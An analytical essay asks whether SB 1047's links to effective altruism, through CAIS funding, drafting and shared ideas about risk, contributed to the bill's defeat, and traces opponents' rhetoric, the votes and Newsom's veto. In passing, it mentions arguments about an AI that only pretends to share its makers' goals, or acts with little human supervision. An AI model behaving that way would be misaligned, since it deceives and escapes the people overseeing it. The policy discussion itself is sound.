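# Did ties to effective altruism damage California's AI safety bill SB 1047?

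## The bill and its links to effective altruism

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill. CAIS had received millions of dollars from donors close to effective altruism, a movement whose name had by then become a political handicap. One explanation of the bill's failure is that this connection seriously damaged it.

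### What the bill required

The final bill applied to developers who used more than $100 million of computing power and more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and to those who spent more than $10 million adapting a model of that size. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains the near-final text of August 2024 clause by clause. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how the developer would test for "critical harm" and guard against it. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer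 had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, have a yearly audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Liability depended on whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. If a developer failed to do so and critical harm followed, the state's attorney general could seek damages and a fine of 10% of the training cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. Without harm or an imminent risk of it, the attorney general could only ask a court for an order. The bill also protected whistleblowers and called for work to begin on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, would open the development of large AI systems to startups, researchers and community groups. Amendments in August, many of them similar to changes suggested by the AI company Anthropic, made the bill less strict by removing a proposed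 state regulator and the penalty of perjury for false statements.

Wiener put out an intent bill, a placeholder that announces what a legislator means to propose, in September 2023. He introduced the full bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported the vote as 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended text on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

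### Effective altruism and its reputation in 2024

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members give to global health or work on the treatment of farm animals. Others prioritize existential risks, or x-risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They argue that the stakes are enormous and that few people work on the problem, so extra effort should do a lot of good even if disaster is unlikely. AI has become one of their main concerns. The largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work in 2024 was Open Philanthropy, which mainly gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its giving at more than $4 billion, across global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community itself.

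"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale. Goldman described the public quarrel over SB 1047 as, at first glance, one between doomers and "accelerationists", who want AI to be developed as fast as possible. Some people called doomers are effective altruists, but many effective altruists have no view on AI, and some of the scientists most worried about AI became worried through their own research.

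Two events had made ties to effective altruism a liability. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving a 25-year sentence for the fraud, Fortune (2024) reported. He had been effective altruism's best-known donor. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after staff and investors revolted. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him had links to effective altruism, and many people in the technology industry blamed the movement for the turmoil. Neither event concerned regulation in California, but a legislator who heard in 2024 that effective altruists were behind a bill might well have thought first of Bankman-Fried's fraud and the failed attempt to remove Altman.

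### Money

A bill can be tied to a movement through money, authorship, or shared ideas about risk. It helps to consider these ties separately because each rests on different evidence and would prove something different.

Open Philanthropy made four grants to CAIS. The first and largest was $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the next two. One was $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*). The other was $4,025,729 in April 2023 for general support (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). The last of the four was $1,866,559 from Open Philanthropy in October 2023.

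These grants total $12,485,288, more than the bill's critics alleged. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that CAIS had received "nearly $10m" from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it. The three grants made before October 2023 add up to $10.6 million. The two large grants for general support account for $9.2 million of that, so Ball's figure may leave out the fellowship grant.

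Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the October grant as an "exit grant" that would cover about one year of operations. Open Philanthropy was therefore already ending its funding of CAIS four months before Wiener introduced the bill, which makes it harder to present CAIS in 2024 as Open Philanthropy's instrument. But a year of running costs from October 2023 would have lasted for nearly all the time the bill was under consideration.

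CAIS had also taken money from FTX. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*, FTX's new management told a court on 25 October 2023 that it wanted records of $6.5 million that FTX had sent to CAIS between May and September 2022, and that CAIS had refused its request. The payments came more than a year before the bill existed, and their importance here is mostly reputational.

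All of this went to CAIS, the research charity. The formal co-sponsor of SB 1047 was the CAIS Action Fund, a separate body that lobbies on CAIS's behalf. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill and often helps to draft it, and the legislator who carries the bill is called its author. The Action Fund's clearest financial tie is to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants for Tallinn and other donors, announced $600,000 of Tallinn's money for the Action Fund in the second half of 2023, and about $909,000 for CAIS.

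Ball also cites housing policy as evidence of years of EA influence over Wiener. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding and has Wiener as a prominent supporter. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. This shows that Wiener and effective altruists had allies in common, but it is weak evidence about AI, since the money went to a housing group for housing work and Wiener had his own reasons to want more homes in San Francisco.

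Open Philanthropy, which funded these grants, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, more than a year after the veto. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change to its growing work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna and to repeated confusion with better-known organisations, and does not mention effective altruism.

### Authorship

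CAIS helped write the bill, though accounts differ on how much it contributed. Ball wrote that CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name", and called Hendrycks its intellectual driving force. Pirate Wires (2024), which published Ball's essay, said in its own reporting only that the Action Fund "helped draft" it. People on the other side of the debate gave similar accounts. The podcast 80,000 Hours introduced Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, as having helped shape the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and has many readers in the movement, credited the three co-sponsors with much of the bill's detail and guessed that CAIS had supplied the technical expertise.

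Wiener's account gives other people a larger role. He told Semafor in February 2024 that he had spent nearly a year meeting people of many views, including some who leaned towards the accelerationists, and that their comments had changed the bill before its introduction. The text kept changing afterwards, including through the August amendments. It is therefore safe to say that CAIS helped to write SB 1047, but the stronger claim rests on an opponent's word and fits the first draft better than the version that reached the governor.

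Calvin said on a May 2024 podcast, quoted by Pirate Wires, that CAIS created the Action Fund partly because it was "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". CAIS wanted a vehicle for more direct policy work, which American tax law restricts for charities. Critics quoted the remark as evidence that CAIS and Wiener were close, but it is at least as good evidence that Wiener sought help with a subject he already cared about.

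### Ideas about risk

That interest seems to have come partly from people near the movement. Astral Codex Ten cites a *New York Times* account in which Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology's future. The blog's author adds that a former girlfriend had once explained AI risk to a state senator and heard months later that he had taken it to heart. The anecdote comes from a friendly source, but it is a plausible account of how such an idea spreads.

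The overlap in ideas is plain from CAIS's purpose, which Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe as reducing catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The style of argument carried over too. In *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, a published summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Calvin compares safety testing to home insurance, arguing that a risk of a few per cent of a really bad outcome is worth some expense to prepare for. This reasoning would come naturally to an effective altruist, but it isn't unique to effective altruism, since actuaries reason the same way.

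People could support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Its threshold of $500 million in damage is far below that, and Calvin told KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that concern about hackers taking down critical infrastructure was reason enough to support it, even for someone who found a machine uprising implausible. It would therefore be wrong to treat every supporter of the bill as a believer in existential risk, or every believer in existential risk as an effective altruist.

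### The other backers

Two of the bill's three co-sponsors did not come out of the effective altruism movement. One of them, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group that wants the gains from AI to be widely shared. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group came up with CalCompute, and someone struck a deal to put its wishes and those of the safety advocates into one bill. The blog jokingly calls the safety camp "our conspiracy" and says explicitly that the group was not part of it.

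Encode Justice was tied to effective altruism by shared ideas and joint work, but the evidence here is too weak to call it an EA organisation. Teenagers founded it to give young people a voice on AI, and Goldman described it as a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI", a phrase that covers bias and fairness as well as catastrophe. It is not among the grantees that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for the second half of 2023, and Ball's essay, which traces the funding of CAIS and California YIMBY, does not mention it. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, worked on the bill with the Action Fund's staff. After the veto, he used the language of the AI safety camp, warning of AI systems that might shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

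The bill had broad support beyond its co-sponsors. On the day of the veto, the co-sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) published a list of supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers and the National Organization for Women. SAG-AFTRA had its own concerns about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. In a later piece that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Ball says that Encode recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to the cause and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

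Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, also supported the bill, and his criticism of Democratic regulation made him hard to portray as a supporter of big government. His support was less independent than the unions', though, because Hendrycks advised xAI on safety, and Astral Codex Ten suspects that Hendrycks had a lot to do with the endorsement.

### Four steps in the claim

To say that ties to effective altruism damaged SB 1047 is to say several things at once:

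1. The ties were real.
2. Opponents used them against the bill.
3. The resulting label changed what decision-makers did, whether legislators or the governor.
4. Without the ties, the bill would have become law.

CAIS links the bill to effective altruism through money, authorship and ideas. Encode Justice links it mainly through ideas, and there is little sign of a link through Economic Security California Action. These ties do not prove that the association damaged the bill. Opponents could have talked about effective altruism all summer without changing a vote, and the label could have cost the bill some votes in the legislature without affecting the governor's decision, if he had other reasons for a veto.

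The fourth step also depends on which tie to effective altruism one imagines removing. If only Open Philanthropy's money were removed, another donor might have paid for the same work and the bill could have stayed as it was. Without CAIS's part in the drafting, somebody else would have had to write the bill, and might have written a different one. Without the concern with catastrophe, little of SB 1047 would remain.

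## How opponents used the links against the bill

Opponents attacked SB 1047 over its links to effective altruism mainly in newsletters, opinion magazines and posts on X. The investors who led the opposition also sent formal letters to Wiener and other legislators, but those letters made other arguments against the bill.

### Dean Ball's essay

Ball made the fullest case, in an essay for Pirate Wires about six months after the bill was introduced, as it approached its Assembly vote. He asks why Wiener, who hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress, kept defending a bill that so much of the city's main industry opposed. He attributes this partly to effective altruists' "longstanding influence" over Wiener, an influence Ball traces back to the housing campaigns, and partly to the California legislature's belief that it must regulate technology for the whole country because Congress will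 not.

Ball's account of how the influence worked begins with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which legislators felt they had to do something about AI but did not know what. He says doomers, mostly with effective altruist money, led nearly all the groups already working on AI policy, and legislators listened to them because they "were the only ones who showed up". Congress then heard from more people through Senate forums, which began in the autumn of 2023 and included more than 150 participants from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups. In May 2024 the Senate's working group largely advised against rushing into onerous rules. According to Ball, California's legislators never consulted more widely in this way, and Wiener turned to CAIS, which in effect drafted the bill.

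Ball describes that circle as "a kind of doomer echo chamber", whose members have worried about AI for decades and whose nonprofits and publications mostly reinforce one another. They reason from ideas such as an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals, or one that improves itself faster and faster. Ball thinks these ideas impress outsiders who can't judge them.

In the essay, Ball also uses the link to explain what he sees as the bill's worst fault. He expected its liability rules to gradually end open-source AI at the frontier, where developers release advanced models for anyone to run and modify. Many effective altruists, he writes, regard open-source AI as a threat to all life, so it "should come as no surprise" that a bill from CAIS would endanger it. This is a more serious use of the association than name-calling, because Ball treats the drafters' beliefs as evidence of the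 bill's purpose.

The links are fairly weak evidence that CAIS controlled the bill's text, because the text differed from what CAIS wanted. By Ball's own account, CAIS had proposed strict rules earlier that year for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher. Wiener (2024) said in an open letter of 20 May that he had personally rejected state licensing of models and automatic liability for damage, both of which prominent people in AI had proposed. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said on a podcast the same month, in remarks quoted by Pirate Wires, that his side gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Wiener and Calvin both had reason to play down CAIS's part, but anyone could check the threshold in the bill.

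### Newsletters, posts and news reports

Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, was blunter in a post urging Californians to block the bill. The post, in Chau's newsletter From the New World, called CAIS an "SBF-funded doomersayer non-profit", using Bankman-Fried's initials, and "an extremist organization". Chau argued, much as Ball had, that CAIS believes AI research may lead to human extinction and that the bill is "consequently" designed to harm AI research itself. After the August amendments, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* complained of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the bill's co-sponsor. Chau also made the argument in the magazine Reason, in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, which named Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn as the movement's backers.

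Yet Chau never relied on the association alone. The post against the bill sums up its case in one sentence, which lists harm to startups, open source and California's lead in research, as well as harm from a regulator staffed by "unelected decels", a term for people who want to slow AI down. Only the point about the regulator concerns who was behind the bill.

When someone posted a list of SB 1047 supporters with ties to effective altruism, including groups that Tallinn funded, Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman, who reported the exchange in July 2024, called the reply a dismissive swipe. It contained no argument and could appeal only to readers who already thought badly of the movement. Tan later gave a different account of the dispute in *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech*, where he said that the threat to startups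 from SB 1047 was "overzealous regulation". By then he was campaigning alongside Wiener for another bill, which may have made the earlier jibe awkward to repeat.

Daniel Jeffries, who runs the company Kentaurus AI, also made different arguments on X than he did to Goldman. On X, he called Hendrycks "incredibly dangerous", accused him of lying about his intentions, and cited Hendrycks's "p(doom)", the probability Hendrycks gives to AI causing catastrophe, as 80%. Speaking to Goldman, he objected to vague safety standards and to a small unelected board that could change them on a whim.

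Journalists spread the association to a wider public. Goldman introduced CAIS as a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, and described the funder as well known for its ties to the "controversial" effective altruism movement. A New York Times report that NZ Herald reprinted called CAIS "a think tank with ties to effective altruism". Both descriptions were accurate, and neither reporter was campaigning against the bill. The Irish Times' *Will California pass an AI law that is dividing Silicon Valley?* (2024), a reprint from the Financial Times, did not name effective altruism but reported that critics cast CAIS as a fringe outfit too concerned with existential risk. Wiener told the paper that the opposition had "tried to paint anyone supporting the Bill as 'doomers'".

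### The Gray Swan episode

Gray Swan, a startup co-founded by Hendrycks that makes security and testing tools for AI models, announced its launch on 16 July 2024. Three days later, Brandon Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires that Hendrycks's role could be a significant conflict of interest. Hendrycks's organisation had helped to write a bill that required outside audits of the largest models, and Gray Swan's first products, Shade and Cygnet, looked useful to companies that would have to comply. Hendrycks might therefore profit from a market that the bill would create. Gorrell added that Hendrycks would also gain power over the whole industry if Gray Swan's tests became the usual way of showing that a model was safe.

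Hendrycks had already answered such suggestions on X. He wrote that the bill's audits were like those done by an accounting firm such as PwC, in that the auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would, not whether its testing was good enough. He also said that Gray Swan had no plan to offer these audits. Gorrell replied that such an auditor still needs test data to inspect, and that a tool like Shade could supply it. That seems right, since a company can profit without auditing anyone if a law makes developers test their models. It is less clear how much Gray Swan would have earned, since the bill covered only a few very large developers and Hendrycks said that most companies were already doing safety tests.

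The Pirate Wires article first said that the bill's new regulator could designate the auditors. Pirate Wires later corrected this error, which had made the conflict look more direct than it was.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it held no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. It said Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten says that he gave away about $20 million in equity after "trolls" tried to use it to discredit him. If that figure is roughly right, the divestment weakens critics' suspicion that he was lobbying for profit.

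Hendrycks announced his divestment more than a month before the Assembly voted, but people continued to bring up his stake. Ball mentioned the divestment but still used the episode to illustrate how easily such conflicts arise, and Fortune mentioned the allegation in November. Critics do have one fair complaint about the timing, which is that Gray Swan was still operating in secret when Hendrycks testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July, so the public could not have weighed his interest in the company at the time.

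### Four arguments under one label

Someone who called SB 1047 an effective altruist or doomer bill might have meant that its backers were disreputable, stood to gain from it, were unrepresentative, or were wrong about the risk. Opponents often did not distinguish between these claims, although the claims differ a good deal in what they imply about the bill itself.

The references to Bankman-Fried are not evidence about the bill itself. A whistleblower clause works the same way no matter who paid its drafters. A legislator who has no time to check a technical claim can reasonably use reputation to decide whom to trust, but legislators had plenty of other people to ask. The prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed the bill, and equally eminent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, had opposed it.

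Self-interest is a better ground for suspicion because it can be tied to particular clauses. Gorrell's readers could ask whether the audit requirement made models safer or merely created customers for Gray Swan. They could ask a similar question about the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body that the amended bill would have created to update the rules. According to The Irish Times, opponents worried that CAIS had lobbied for influence over the board, and Wiener dismissed their arguments as "a conspiracy theory".

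The opponents also had financial interests, and much larger ones. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm offered this as proof that it understood the technology, but it also stood to lose money if its predictions about the bill came true. It had also invested in the startup of Li, whom opponents regularly cited as an academic critic. About half of the startups that Y Combinator supported worked on AI. These interests don't show that the opponents were wrong, just as Hendrycks's stake did not show that audits were a bad idea, but they make it hard to hold financial interest against only one side.

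Ball's complaint that Wiener listened to a small circle bears indirectly on the bill's merits, because a bill written by like-minded people may well impose costs that none of them noticed. The two sides disagreed about whether he had consulted too narrowly. Midha (2024), a partner at a16z, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published, that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener (2024) answered on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that he had released the intent bill of September 2023 to get early comments, that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had approached that year, and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. He later told the Financial Times that his team had spent 18 months talking to "anyone that would meet with us", including Li. Ng confirmed to Goldman that he had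 spoken to Wiener, so the industry did get a hearing, but he thought that the amendments had not dealt with his concerns.

Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) cited a poll in which 77% of likely voters supported the bill, but CAIS had commissioned the poll, and voters' answers on an unfamiliar bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. Ball claimed that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill, but he seems to have counted mainly the technology industry and its allies. By September, the actors' union also supported the bill, and about 100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

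The claim that the backers were wrong about the risk concerns the bill's merits, because if advanced AI could not cause a catastrophe, the bill would have imposed burdens and brought almost no benefits. Ng complained of "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks" in *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024). NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry letter, called the bill's harms "theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.

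That research responds to a fear of machines acting on their own. It has little bearing on the risk that a person will use a model to help make a weapon, which was the first harm on the bill's list. Wiener made the same distinction when he told the Financial Times that he was concerned about attacks on the electric grid or the banking system and about chemical and biological weapons, not *The Terminator*. Calvin had also argued that people could support the bill without accepting extinction scenarios. Opponents still had a case on these nearer dangers. The New York Times reported that studies by OpenAI and others had found that the AI of the day was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Supporters replied that the next models might be, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had told Congress in 2023 that AI could soon help unskilled people mount large biological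 attacks. Reasonable people could disagree about this in 2024, and knowing who had funded CAIS would not have helped them decide.

### What the investors' letters argued

Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter, dated 2 August 2024, never mentions effective altruism, CAIS or doomers. In it, the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill would reach startups because training costs were rising and it also covered modified models. He also objected to the penalty of perjury, new civil liability, vague definitions, the shutdown requirement and the treatment of open-source models. He warned that developers would leave California, and argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. Midha's interview doesn't mention the movement either. Midha comes closest to the doomer label when he calls safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical".

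Y Combinator's letter, which more than 140 AI startup founders signed in June, seems to have been similar. The passages that Politico, Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* and Wiener quoted are about liability for other people's misuse of a model, vague wording, open source and the risk of driving talent out of the state, and none refers to effective altruism. The most inflammatory passage said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener put this claim first in his reply and called it "categorically false", since perjury requires a knowing lie. Shortly before amendments removed the penalty, Ramaswamy answered that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and might be prosecuted for leaving something out.

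Other companies kept to the same subjects. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes letters in which Meta warned that the bill would deter innovation and Google warned that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that companies would leave the state and that the issue should be left to the federal government.

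Wiener's reply to the two investment firms covered their podcasts and social media posts as well as their letters, and it also did not mention effective altruism or CAIS. He may have thought it unwise to repeat an attack on his allies, or the firms' official statements may have contained no such attack to rebut.

The reason for the difference in tone was probably practical. A company that wants a legislator to amend or drop a bill gains little by insulting the people who helped write it, while readers on X may enjoy the insult. Tan's company signed a sober letter about liability, and Tan made the joke about EA online. But the claim that the bill dealt with imaginary dangers appeared in both settings, and a legislator could have picked it up from Ng or Midha without hearing about effective altruism.

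## Whether the label changed the votes and the veto

### The legislature

SB 1047 passed the legislature with large majorities. In six committee votes between April and early July 2024, members voted against it only once, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, with seven senators not voting. These early votes are a weak test of the label's effect because, as Trazzi (2025) says in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*, most people began to pay attention only between May and September.

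By the August votes, opponents had spent months talking about CAIS and its donors. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), though some accounts give 49 to 15. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by a reported 29 to 9. Three fewer senators voted for the bill than in May and eight more voted against it, even though the amendments had made it less strict.

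Opposition grew over the summer, and the label may have contributed, but the Assembly's roll call reveals little about whether it did. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no. One of the Democrats, Jacqui Irwin, wrote a bill that makes AI developers publish information about their training data, so a no vote did not necessarily mean hostility to AI regulation. About 13 more members attended that day but did not vote, which has the same effect as voting no because a bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly. Some of the members who voted no or did not vote may have distrusted the bill's backers. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had all opposed the bill by then, and any of them could have changed the same votes.

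The bill passed the legislature despite any votes the label may have lost it. Six more votes in the Assembly would have given the bill the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto, but California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so those votes would probably not have saved it.

Some people who worried about AI were surprised that the bill had got so far. On the forum LessWrong, a user called Akash asked before the veto, in *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047*, why a bill that the major AI companies opposed had not died in its first three committees. Akash suggested five reasons:

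- Industry had less power over AI legislation than people thought.
- Its influence was greater in Washington than in Sacramento.
- It had noticed the bill too late.
- Wiener was very good at building coalitions.
- Companies find it hard to fight a bill that asks so little of them.

Akash was guessing, but it is telling that someone looking for the forces at work on the bill did not think of its backers' reputation. Another possibility raised in the discussion, that industry still expected to win and had not needed to act sooner, was close to the truth. White and Korte (2024) report in the Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that critics put more of their hopes in Newsom with each vote they lost.

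### The public

Most voters polled about the bill supported it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% in support and 20% against, but critics objected to the poll's wording. The institute then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, one of the bill's leading opponents, and varied the order in which people heard each side's arguments. The new poll found 62% in support and 25% against, with majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) in favour.

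Opponents had released their own poll, which supporters called biased because its question presented the bill as creating a new bureaucracy and threatening innovation. The joint poll is better evidence because a supporter and an opponent had agreed on the wording, though most voters were still unfamiliar with the bill.

The joint poll's main results can't show how the label would have affected voters who heard it, because they compare political parties and responses to each side's arguments rather than people who did and didn't know about the bill's links to effective altruism. The results do suggest that Newsom was not giving in to public anger at "doomers". Ball himself guessed that Newsom announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice, which would make sense only if Newsom expected the veto to be unpopular.

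### The letters from Congress

Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on 15 August to oppose the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. In the passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, they argued that methods for testing AI safety were "still in their infancy", that developers could not control what people did with open-source models, and that the bill would hurt California's economy for little gain in safety. None of these passages mentions effective altruism or the people who funded CAIS.

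In one passage that does resemble the doomer charge, the members complained that the bill focused on extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring "demonstrable" risks such as disinformation and deepfakes. Opponents who talked about effective altruism said much the same, but so did many researchers who study bias and disinformation and have no interest in protecting the AI industry. The members could have got the argument from either group or thought of it themselves.

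Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker from San Francisco, then issued her own statement against the bill. Like the House members, she cited an op-ed by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom she described as "viewed as California's top AI academic". Li had argued that the bill's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would wreck open-source AI.

According to Trazzi, who compared the letters with the bill, talking points from Andreessen Horowitz's early lobbying reappeared in Li's arguments, then in those of members of Congress, and finally in Pelosi's statement. Similar wording does not prove each person copied the last, especially since several were responding to the same clauses. But if Trazzi is right, the arguments that spread were mostly about open source and innovation. Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener never mentioned effective altruism, and there is no sign that Li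 or Pelosi added it. Trazzi also thinks the kill-switch claim was false from the start, because the shutdown rule did not apply to open models such as Meta's. If so, this mistake about the text may have hurt the bill more in Congress than any objection to its authors.

Members of Congress rarely comment on state bills, and Trazzi found no earlier case in which Pelosi had opposed a member of her own party in this way. Lofgren also lobbied state lawmakers. She wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, whose district overlaps with hers, and contacted others before an important vote. Rivas still voted for the bill. The intervention from Washington therefore mattered mainly as a signal to Newsom, who was close to Pelosi and would make the final decision.

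### What Newsom said

At Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom said on 17 September that he wanted to preserve California's "dominance" in AI and worried about the bill's "chilling effect". That day, the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket. Bettors had given it almost even odds after months of attacks on its backers, and lowered them when the governor talked about competitiveness. Ball thought the market was thinly traded and its odds poor, so it is only a rough guide to what informed people expected.

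Newsom did not treat fear of catastrophe as a fringe belief. In an interview at the conference, he spoke of a deep responsibility to address "some of those more extreme concerns", which he said many people shared, including AI's strongest promoters (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*). He also said he had heard two leaders in the field argue backstage about whether he should sign. He said the decision was one of those that depended on how persuasive the last caller had been.

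*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions neither effective altruism nor CAIS, and calls the bill well-intentioned. Newsom objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. He argued that because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, it might miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, without considering whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

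He disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve", and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He said the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing, but that such a law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks".

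This language resembles the charge that SB 1047 was about imaginary dangers, and Wiener seems to have taken it that way. In his statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He added that the governor's office could have raised its objections while there was still time to change the text.

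However, the language has a more direct source than the campaign against effective altruism. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help the state develop an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. His veto message uses almost the same words, "empirical trajectory analysis", so the phrase probably came from the plans for this group. The House members had also contrasted demonstrable and hypothetical risks in their letter six weeks earlier. Li and the House members had opposed the bill, and they may well have helped persuade Newsom that the evidence for it was weak.

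If doubts about the evidence influenced Newsom, the bill's focus on catastrophes hurt it. Effective altruism may be part of the reason the bill had that focus, and in that sense the movement's ideas reduced support for the bill. But a senator with no connection to the movement would have faced the same objection to the same text.

### Other explanations for the veto

Many supporters did not believe Newsom's veto message, which called the bill too narrow. They argued that he could have asked Wiener to widen it if he really thought so, and that hardly any of the bill's opponents wanted stricter rules for small developers. If the supporters are right, Newsom's silence about effective altruism is only weak evidence that the bill's ties to it did not affect his decision, since he might have left that out along with his other reasons.

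White and Korte attribute the veto mainly to Newsom's ties to the technology industry. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Opponents also hired some lobbyists with ties to the governor. This shows that prominent opponents had access to Newsom and had given him reason to be grateful, but it doesn't prove that he vetoed the bill at a donor's request.

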